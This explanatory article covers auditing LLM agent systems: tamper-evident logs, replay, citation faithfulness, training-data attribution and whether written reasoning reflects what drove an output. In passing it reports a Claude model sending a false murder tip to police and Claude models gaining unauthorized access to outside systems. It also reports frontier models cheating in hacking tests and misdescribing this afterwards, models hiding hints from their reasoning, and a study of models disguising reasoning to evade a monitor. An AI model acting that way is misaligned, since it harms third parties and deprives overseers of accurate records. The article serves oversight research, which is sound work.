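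If agent A fills in the field by writing "income confirmed: yes", the rule becomes decidable, but the verdict depends on the agent's claim being true. The software that fetches the payroll record should instead write the record's identity and figure into the log. The second source must also be independent, since matching figures don't confirm the income if agent B copied 2,300 from the loan file.

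The proposition applies only to what an auditor can decide from the record. Investigators can sometimes check a rule using evidence from elsewhere. For example, a payroll company's own log might show whether the lender had asked for the applicant's details. Adding a field to the record can't settle every rule, because some, such as "Treat irregular income fairly", require judgement. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

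### Records that reveal changes

Suppose that after the applicant complains, an employee changes 2,300 to 3,200 in the log, so that the error appears to be the officer's. Whether anyone could notice depends on how the lender protects its records. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- **Level 0, none.** Anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a sign. An ordinary database table is usually like this.
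- **Level 1, append-only.** The system accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
- **Level 2, hash-chained.** Each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it.
- **Level 3, signed.** A digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them.

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that software calculates from data. Changing a single digit in the data gives a completely different hash. In a chain, the hash of entry i is hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function, rᵢ is the content of the entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. Changing 2,300 to 3,200 in an entry would change that entry's hash, which would no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

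An employee who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, leaving a consistent chain. Signatures make this harder because the employee would also need the secret signing key. But the lender usually holds that key and could sign a rewritten log. It can make such a rewrite detectable by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every day, since a rewritten log wouldn't match the hashes the auditor already has.

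Signing an old log can't show that nobody changed it before it was signed. Even the strongest protection preserves whatever the system wrote, including errors, so a signed log of the loan would still contain agent A's false income figure.

### How practical this is

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of evidence, all from tools that members of the team built.

The researchers first scanned six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with software that looks for security weaknesses in code without running it. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The paper argues that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

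This evidence is indirect because the scan didn't measure what the projects log, and a project could check its inputs badly and still keep good records. The findings are also unconfirmed warnings, and only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, they classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the assistant deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

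A more persuasive experiment tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's policies, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis also writes a hash-chained and signed record. It blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had compiled, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users wouldn't notice this, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. These delays exclude the time a person takes to review a held call. Because the researchers chose the attacks, the test can't show how Aegis would cope with an attacker who had studied it. Aegis's records identify the component that made a call, but not the full chain of agents that led to it.

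The last experiment tested whether an auditor could work out which agent wrote what when the logs are gone. The method slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret pattern, which an auditor with the key can later look for in the final text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, accuracy was only 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives.

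That would rarely be enough to settle a dispute, and someone has to build the pattern into the agents in advance. In the loan case, the method might show which agent wrote a sentence of the memo, but it couldn't recover the bank statements, a blocked attempt or the officer's approval, because the final text contains no trace of them.

### Running the case again

A replay reruns a recorded case from its stored inputs to check whether the result is the same. A different result from a fixed scoring formula means that the formula or the record has changed, but an agent's result can also differ for several harmless reasons.

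One is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. If agent A gives the wrong figure, "2,300", a 5% chance and the correct one, "3,200", most of the rest, it will misread the same statement about once in 20 runs.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the most probable token, but small numerical differences between runs can remain. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers often process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of additions inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the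 text may then diverge.

The vendor may also have retired the model version, or kept its name while changing the model behind it. A lender that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own servers can keep a copy, which is harder with a hosted model. Finally, if agent B consulted a web page or a credit record, the same query may return something different a month later.

To limit these problems, the lender can store the result of every tool call and feed the stored results back to the agents during a replay. Changes in the outside data then no longer affect the replay, which leaves only differences in the model. This also stops the replay from taking real actions, such as sending the applicant a second refusal letter.

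The lender can still learn little from a single replay. If agent A misreads the statement 5% of the time, one replay will probably return 3,200, and a hasty reviewer might conclude that somebody had altered the log. The lender would need about 60 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the misreading at least once. It should therefore report how often each result occurred, and treat the original trace, not the replay, as the evidence of what happened in the applicant's case.

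### W3C PROV and OpenTelemetry

Two public standards cover parts of this work, and neither was designed for explaining decisions made by language models.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV in 2013 as a general way to describe where data came from. PROV has three basic types: entities, such as a document or a number; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, which are responsible for activities and can be people, organizations or software. In the loan case, the bank statements and the figure 2,300 are entities. A PROV record would link the figure to the extraction that generated it and the extraction to the statements it used, and would show that agent A acted on behalf of the lender.

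PROV has no standard terms for a model version, a set of instructions, a blocked tool call or an approval, so each organization has to add its own. Its links record where information came from but not whether it supports a claim, so the lender would need something like Wang and colleagues' typed graphs to record that the bank statements contradict the figure of 2,300.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard that engineers use to monitor running software. It divides a trace into spans, which are timed operations such as model calls. A span can contain smaller spans. The standard's conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature, the token counts, and the agents and tools involved. Software from different vendors can then produce comparable traces.

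The conventions published in 2025 made recording message content optional and advised against capturing it by default, because it can be large and sensitive. With the default settings, the lender might know that agent A took four seconds and produced 60 tokens, but not that its output included the figure 2,300. Operators also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is suitable for finding slow servers, but it could omit the trace for a refused applicant.

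Other omissions are harder to fix by changing a setting. Ren and colleagues note that the conventions have no field for the date to which an input applies, or for the intent behind a trade. They also cite research finding that such traces are much better for detecting a failure than for finding where it began. A likely reason, identified by Nian and colleagues, is that a typical trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so a reviewer has to infer the connections. OpenTelemetry doesn't make records tamper-evident either.

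A lender could use OpenTelemetry to collect the events and PROV to describe how the data in those events is related. It would still have to define its own fields for approvals, blocked attempts and the second source of income, and protect the resulting record with hashes or signatures.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Records are of little use if nobody examines them. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form without a name or contact details and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

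The police learned of this on October 7, 81 days later, when Anthropic notified them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticized the company for taking two months to notify them.

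The police had the text, but nothing in it identified the sender. Anthropic could later give the date, the model and the task, so it must have kept some record of the run. An entry for that tool call would have made it easy to check a rule against submitting forms to outside sites without approval. The detection delay, as Nian and colleagues define it, could even have been close to zero, because it ends once the record contains enough to determine that a violation occurred. It doesn't include the time before someone reads the entry, or the time an organization takes to notify the people affected.

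Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) listed submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and described the impact of the known cases as minimal. The company has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests. Checking each submission before it was sent would have been less drastic, and could have stopped the tip instead of only recording it.

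Reading the records afterwards is a large task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for separate and more serious cases, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed some transcripts from runs with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which were under 2% of the total but far more than people could have read. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity, though this result depends partly on how reliably one model can review another's transcripts.

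### What the records cost

Storage grows quickly if software saves everything an agent receives, because many agents resend the whole conversation to the model at each step. If each of 40 steps adds 2,000 tokens, saving the full input every time means storing 1.64 million tokens, or about 6.6 megabytes at four bytes per token. Saving only what each step adds takes 80,000 tokens, or about 0.3 megabytes, and a reviewer can rebuild the full inputs from these additions. Scanned documents and copies of web pages take up more.

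Privacy is harder to deal with. Bank statements can reveal an applicant's medical treatment, religious donations and payments to relatives, none of which the lender needs to calculate a debt ratio. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn that detailed traces increase the amount of sensitive data an organization holds, require controls on access and retention, and give attackers another target. The GDPR limits how much personal data organizations can collect and how long they can keep it, so they can't lawfully log everything and keep it forever by default in Europe. Nian and colleagues recognize the conflict but don't establish which methods would protect privacy while keeping records good enough for an audit.

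Deleting or correcting an entry in a hash chain breaks the chain. The lender can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It should combine the data with a random value before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could guess an income by hashing likely figures until one matched. When the applicant proves that she earns 3,200, the lender can add a correction that points to the original entry, so that later decisions use the right figure and the mistake stays on record.

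Deletion still limits what can be checked later. If the lender deletes the statements after six months but keeps their hash, it can confirm that a file the applicant produces is identical to the one agent A read. If she no longer has the file, nobody can recover its contents from the hash. Similarly, deleting her address from agent C's input record would protect her privacy, but nobody could then rerun the case to test whether the address affected the recommendation.

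A reasonable compromise is to set a separate retention period for each kind of data. The lender could keep the income figure, its sources, the policy version, the approval and the model version for as long as an applicant can bring a claim, and in the United States for at least the 25 months that Regulation B usually requires. It could let only a few reviewers see the full statements and delete unrelated transactions early, as long as it keeps every line needed to calculate the income, including payments that agent A overlooked. Without those payments, a reviewer could not tell that the figure of 2,300 was wrong.

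## Tracing each claim to its source data

Even with a complete record of the loan run, somebody has to connect each sentence of agent C's memo to the data behind it. A reviewer can do this one claim at a time:

1. **Split the output into single claims.** "Debts are 47.8% of income, above the 40% limit" makes one claim about the applicant and another about the policy.
2. **Find the cited passage.** The document must exist, and the reviewer needs the version the agent received.
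3. **Check that the passage supports the claim.** The policy should give a limit of 40% for this kind of loan.
4. **Check that the model used the passage.** Agent C could have written 40% because that limit appeared in its training data, and then cited the policy.
5. **Follow the passage back to the original record.** Agent C took the income from agent A's output, so the reviewer has to continue to the bank statements.

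The memo's income figure matches agent A's output exactly, and agent C did use that output, so the figure would pass the first four steps and fail only at the fifth.

Even splitting an answer into claims takes some care, because citations can be attached to the wrong words. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long the character Gabby spends in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) The answer had citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the information the user had asked for. A reviewer who checked only the existing citations would overlook the missing one.

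### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a retrieved document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model could have produced "Berlin" from its training and then looked for a document containing the word, which is called post-rationalization. The output would be the same, so a reader can't tell whether this happened. Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for supporting documents. Wallat and colleagues consider such systems' citations unfaithful by design, so a buyer should ask a vendor which order its system uses.

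A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true. If the policy sets the limit at 40%, the memo is right, wherever agent C got the number. Faithfulness matters when the lender has to explain the procedure "actually applied" and when documents change. If the lender raises its limit to 45% and agent C keeps writing 40% from training, citations that were correct for months will become wrong.

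### Planting words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from real users, each with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. They then took a short cited statement (typically two to four tokens, such as "Emperor penguin") from each answer, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The added words have no factual context, so a model that cites the altered document for them is probably matching words.

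| Document that received the pasted words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for other information | 55% |

These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the original statement reappeared. Wallat and colleagues summarize the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but that figure measures how often one model cited text because of planted words. A deployed system's ordinary citations could be unfaithful far less often. The result also holds only if pasting in the words doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, which the researchers did not verify.

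Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They worked out how often the model would cite the same document without the pasted words, and subtracted that rate:

attributable rate = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | words not planted)

The control matters most for documents that the answer already cites for another sentence. The researchers picked these documents because they were cited, so the citation rate without planting was 100%. After planting, the model cited them somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look alarming without this baseline. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. This doesn't make the original 55% an artefact, since Wallat and colleagues also looked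 for citations of the planted statement, but they had no control rate to subtract.

Khan and Bhuyan's main measure used retrieved passages that the answer had not cited. The attributable rates were 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of citations on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 2.9% on questions about other web text. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing the article on Ledger. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

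They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3.0 points worse on the web text. The experiment could probably detect a change of about seven points, but it might have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages instead of searching as they had in training. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the reward did not depend on whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

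Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer only from the passages and the altered passage did contain the planted words. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result. In the Ledger case, the first answer may well have drawn on the Ledger article. The test does establish that the citation can follow the wording, so a reviewer can't treat a citation as proof of where the answer came from.

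### A memo with twelve citations

Suppose agent C's full memo has 12 citations, each with a one in seven chance of being unfaithful. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are faithful is (6/7)¹² ≈ 16%. On average, 1.7 of the 12 would be unfaithful.

The chance that a memo's citations are all faithful depends heavily on the rate of unfaithful citations. At the 2.9% that Khan and Bhuyan found for web text, the chance rises from 16% to about 70%. The errors are probably not independent, since all the claims in a memo come from the same model and many share documents. If unfaithful citations cluster in certain memos, more than 16% of memos would be entirely faithful, but the others would contain more errors each. A lender would need to measure the rate on its own documents, with the model it uses.

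### Changing the source to see whether the claim follows

The lender can test whether agent C used the policy by changing the limit from 40% to 42% in a copy and rerunning the agent with that copy and otherwise identical inputs. The recommendation should stay the same, because 47.8% exceeds both limits, but the memo should give the limit as 42%. If it still gives 40% and cites the policy, the number came from another source.

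In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used this method on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. One model followed an altered passage and wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, which is false but faithful to the source. In another case, the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model wrote the true date, 1037, while citing two of those passages.

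Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from the models' training. This share rose with model size within the Qwen family. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. The 1.2% to 15.7% range is lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57% partly because the tests measure different things. Wallat and colleagues planted words to detect citations attached without support, whereas changing a value detects answers produced without the documents. Their test was also designed to provoke the behavior.

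Anyone copying the method should replace the value everywhere. In their first version, Abbas and colleagues overlooked the passage titles, so a model could read "2016" in a heading above text that said "2029", which roughly doubled the measured rates. Changes should also be small, because a model that rejects an absurd date may be showing good judgement. When the researchers moved dates by two to five years, 4.6% of one model's claims came from training, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. The largest model often reported the altered value but added that the source looked wrong.

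Checking whether a passage supports a claim cannot replace this test. Many systems use a second model for that check, and Abbas and colleagues found that such checkers did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the passage or from the first model's training. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model writes a claim and then picks a passage that agrees with it. That explanation holds in ordinary use, when the passage and the model's training agree, but in their experiment the altered passage contradicted every claim that came from training, and the checkers still missed it. Comparing the numbers directly would have caught the mismatch, so a lender should do this for dates, incomes and limits before using a model to judge support.

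The researchers also looked for a way to identify these claims without altering the documents. The best signals compared the model's probabilities for a value with and without the passages. But at most 45% of the claims they flagged came from training, so most warnings would have been false. The signals detect whether a model can produce a value without the documents, even if it took the value from them. One model could produce the original value unaided for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of them.

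### How citations arise inside a model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives a possible reason why citations follow wording. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated document of the same form. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket.

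When the model answered "What is the capital of Uganda?", its early layers matched "Uganda" in the question with "Uganda" in the document. Components in the middle layers carried that signal forward, and it affected whether the later layers produced a citation. No single component controlled the citing behavior, although disrupting one reduced it by more than 60%. If citing depended on having taken the answer from the document, the model's internal representation of the answer should have been among the strongest influences, but it was not.

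Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that triggers citations may run in parallel with the one that produces answers, using shortcuts such as matching names. In a further experiment that supports this, strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. However, the researchers didn't map how the model produces its answers, so they haven't shown that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one fairly small model, mostly with one document at a time.

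### LEDGER's graph of claims and evidence

Testing a citation covers one link, but an agent's final claim may depend on a long series of files, calculations and checks. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), a system for reviewing agents' work, arranges these in a graph that a reviewer can follow backwards from a claim. It runs alongside the agent and builds the graph in layers.

| Layer | Contents | How LEDGER produces it |
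|---|---|---|
| Trace records | Messages, tool calls, results, file references and times | Fixed rules copy and index the session transcript |
| Evidence nodes | One unit of work, such as a command with its result, or an object such as a table or plot | A model groups and labels the trace records |
| Workflow nodes | A phase of the task: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim | A model groups the evidence nodes |
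| Typed edges | The relations between nodes | A model infers them from the records |

The six types of edge are *frames*, *uses*, *produces*, *informs*, *checked_by* and *supports*. They run in the order things happened. A reviewer starts at a claim, follows the *supports* edges back to the evidence, and opens the original records behind it.

Only the trace records are a direct copy of what the software captured. Kim and colleagues warn that the rest is an interpretation that can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so LEDGER keeps the records visible for checking. A reviewer should treat a *supports* edge as a suggestion about where to look.

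LEDGER was tested on two tasks, both carried out by the coding agent Codex. In one, Codex cleaned a set of hourly air-quality readings and described the daily pattern of each pollutant. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked that failure to the repair and the successful rerun. It also linked the reported patterns to the plot and tables behind them. A reviewer could also open a table of missing readings to judge whether the data supported the findings.

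The other task was to add a function to NetworkX, a Python graph library, to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. Codex then checked how similar functions treat missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned one passing run. The graph showed the two runs separately, so a reviewer could see which behavior each had tested.

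These examples show what a reviewer can do with the graph, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with it than with a plain log. They also didn't measure how often the inferred edges were wrong, or whether LEDGER would build the same graph twice from the same session. In both examples the agent had noticed and repaired its own problem, whereas in the loan run nobody noticed the misread income.

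### From 47.8% back to the bank statements

Applied to the loan, a graph of this kind would let a reviewer work back from the refusal:

| Starting from | Edge to follow back | What the reviewer reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to refuse | *supports* | The ratio of 47.8% and the limit of 40% |
| Ratio of 47.8% | *produces* | The division of 1,100 by 2,300 |
| The division | *uses* | Agent A's income figure, 2,300 |
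| Income of 2,300 | *produces* | Agent A's reading of the statements |
| Agent A's reading | *uses* | The bank statements, which show 3,200 |

Every edge in this path would be accurate, and the path would look complete. Even a reviewer who opens the statements can miss the error. Suppose the statements show three regular monthly payments of 1,500, 800 and 900, but agent A adds and cites only the first two. Both cited lines exist and add up to 2,300, but the total is wrong because it leaves out the 900. To verify a total, a reviewer therefore has to check the source for everything that belongs in it, as well as check the cited lines.

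The absence of a *checked_by* edge from the income figure would be a more visible warning. But a model infers these edges, and it might add one because agent B looked up outside records, even if those records contained only the applicant's credit history. The reviewer should open the tool result to see what agent B compared. LEDGER also has no edge for contradiction, unlike Wang and colleagues' typed graphs.

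The lender can reduce this guesswork by having agent A return the page, line and amount of every payment it counted or left out. Ordinary software could then add up the counted payments and store the links in the record. Kim and colleagues also recommend replacing inferred links with recorded ones wherever possible.

### Claims that come from training

Some claims aren't based on any retrieved document. For example, agent C's memo might add that borrowers with a ratio near 50% often default, even though this isn't in the policy, statements or outside records. The claim presumably came from the model's training.

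Tracing a claim to a model's training data is much harder than checking a citation. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, distinguishes attribution where the source is recorded, as when a system keeps the retrieved passage with the answer, from attribution where the source must be inferred. Tracing a claim to training data requires inference because training adjusts the model's weights without recording which document contributed to a later sentence.

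The most direct way to trace a claim is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The tool searches about 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest word sequences in an answer that appear exactly in the data, keeps those that are long and unusual, and retrieves up to ten matching extracts for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the answer. Because the tool uses an index sorted in advance, the process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

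A user checking the statement that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", for instance, can open a training document containing those words and judge whether its source is reliable. But Liu and colleagues caution against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. A common phrase may appear in many documents that had little effect on the answer, and a model can learn a fact from a document but later express it in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness with computer code, where renaming variables broke long matches into short ones and the true source no longer ranked first.

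Influence functions address the causal question. They estimate how a model's output would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. Retraining a large model for every example is impossible, so the method uses an approximation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score for a training example z and an output z′ as:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

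L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a text. The gradient ∇L describes how that error changes as the weights change, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. A high score means that learning from z should also have reduced the error on z′. The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which language models rarely reach. H is so large that researchers have to approximate it too.

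A passage that influences a model to give a fact may not state that fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched 160 billion tokens of training text for the sources of facts given by an 8-billion-parameter model. Their influence method was worse than keyword search at finding passages that stated a fact, but better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact. They tested this by training the model for one more step on each passage. Many of the influential passages only reinforced common names or types of relation.

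Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test on small models. They trained one model on a full set of texts and another without the texts containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and confirmed that the second model had not learned it. They then checked whether influence scores could be used to identify the removed texts. The high-scoring texts were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing training data or changing its weight.

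Newer work tries to distinguish an answer's real source from other texts on the same subject. *DataDignity* (2026) further trains models on invented articles, so that the source of each answer is known, and adds decoys that cover the same topic but omit the crucial fact. On disguised questions, its trained ranking method placed the source in the top ten an average of 13.2 percentage points more often than the best existing method. Tracing is harder with ordinary training data, because thousands of documents may state the same fact and no single one has to be the source. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model with tracing built in. It links its output to parts of the input, named concepts and training data. It finds the training data by retrieving similar text, so it suggests possible sources without establishing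 that they caused the output.

A lender using a commercial model usually can't apply any of these methods, because the developer keeps the training data private. Even if it could, finding a web page that says borrowers with high ratios often default would not show that the statement is true or that it is part of the lender's policy. If the refusal depends on that statement, the lender should either find a reliable document that supports it and add the document to the file, or delete the statement and assess the application again without it.

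## Whether the model's written reasoning shows what drove the output

A model's written reasoning may describe steps that played no part in its answer, just as the model can cite a document that played no part. Reviewers still tend to read the reasoning first, because it is in ordinary language and sets out an argument step by step. The log records only that agent C received the lender's policy, while the reasoning may show agent C comparing 47.8% with the 40% limit.

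Another reason to take this text seriously is that the model can use it to compute its answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for later ones. When agent C writes "1,100 ÷ 2,300 = 47.8%", it stores a result that it can use later. But the model can also work things out in its internal layers without writing them down, and the text doesn't have to match that internal computation.

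An explanation requested afterwards is weaker evidence. If the loan officer asks agent C a week later why it recommended refusal, the reply is new text, which can't have caused the recommendation.

Written reasoning can mislead a reviewer by leaving out a real cause. Suppose the loan file contains a branch manager's note saying "probably a refusal". Agent C might follow the note but write only about the debt ratio. Written reasoning can also include a reason that had no effect. Agent C might write a paragraph about the applicant's short time in her job, even though it would have recommended refusal if she had worked there longer. She could then wait a year before reapplying because of that explanation, and be refused again.

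### Planting a hint

The standard test for a missing cause is to add one on purpose:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the input that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those mention the hint in the written reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". In another, the user's question suggested a wrong answer. The largest fall in accuracy, about 36 percentage points, occurred when GPT-3.5 was given a suggested answer. The models' written reasoning supported their wrong answers and almost never mentioned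 the "(A)" pattern or the user's suggestion.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length, using hints such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Both models are now well out of date, so a reviewer shouldn't apply either figure to a current system.

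Some answers also change by chance because of sampling. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions with four options each. After the hint, the model switches to the hinted option 240 times and to each of the two remaining options 20 times. About 20 of the 240 switches are probably due to chance, which leaves 220 caused by the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 66 cases, the rate is 66/220, or 30%, instead of 66/240, or 27.5%. The correction is small here, but it can change the result greatly when a hint has little effect.

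*Monitoring Monitorability* describes a larger set of OpenAI tests that includes planted changes of this kind. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data along with code, including a way to filter out cases where chance dominates (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The tests are scored with g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases that a reader of the reasoning catches by the share of harmless cases that the reader passes. A reader who catches 80% and passes 90% scores 0.72, and one who flags everything scores zero.

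A lender could run a simpler version on its own system. It would take applications that agent C recommends approving, add the manager's note to a copy of each, and count how often the recommendation changes and how often the reasoning mentions the note. The lender has to decide beforehand what counts as a mention, because a sentence like "The file contains a manager's note" shows that agent C read the note, but not that it relied on it.

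The lender can edit the written reasoning to test whether a stated reason had any effect, which planting a hint can't show. It could stop agent C partway, change the ratio from 47.8% to 37.8% in the text so far, and let the agent continue. If agent C then recommends approval, it was relying on the written ratio. If it still recommends refusal, the ratio may not have mattered, or the model may have recalculated it from the income and debts in its input.

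### What current models leave out

Newer evidence comes from tests without planted hints. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system. Each test has rules about what the model may attack. A second model read the full record of each run and marked any action that broke those rules or went outside the task. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The researchers could then compare the recorded action with the reasoning around it.

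The models often did not reason about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it varies how much it writes, if anything, for each action. In other cases, the written reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it, so the reasoning was informative when present.

Asking the models afterwards was no more reliable. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

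These results come from cybersecurity tests, so they don't show how often the same omissions would occur in loan memos. Leaving out an action also differs somewhat from hiding its cause, since the model may not have represented the action as cheating. But a reviewer faces a similar problem in both cases, because the written reasoning is missing at the step that matters.

How much a reviewer can conclude from silence depends on how often the model mentions such causes. Suppose the manager's note drives one refusal in ten, and agent C mentions the note in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. If the reasoning for a refusal does not mention the note, the chance that the note drove it is:

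(0.1 × 0.75) ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%

The reviewer started at 10%, so reading the reasoning has hardly changed the estimate. Silence about a bias would be equally weak evidence at the same mention rate. If agent C mentioned the note 90% of the time, silence would reduce the chance to about 1.1%. Even at the lower mention rate, a single line such as "the manager expects a refusal, so I should refuse" would be a strong reason to investigate.

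### The case for reading it anyway

A model can easily leave a planted hint out of its written reasoning, because it can copy the hinted answer without working anything out. On a task that takes many steps, the model often does the computation in the written text, so it may not reach its answer if it leaves steps out.

METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which Emmons and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro difficult science questions. They told the models to disguise their reasoning as being about another subject, for example by making a biology problem look like physics. A monitoring model then checked for reasoning about a second subject. Neither Gemini model could evade the monitor without a significant loss of accuracy. This suggests that the models needed to write down the real steps, at least on questions that hard.

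Other work supports reading the model's written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor with access to the reasoning did better than one that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the method imperfect but promising, and recommended investing in it alongside other safety methods. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind credit their team with moving the field away from the belief that written reasoning is "often unfaithful". They are judging the influence of their own work, but the experiments on hard tasks give some grounds for the change.

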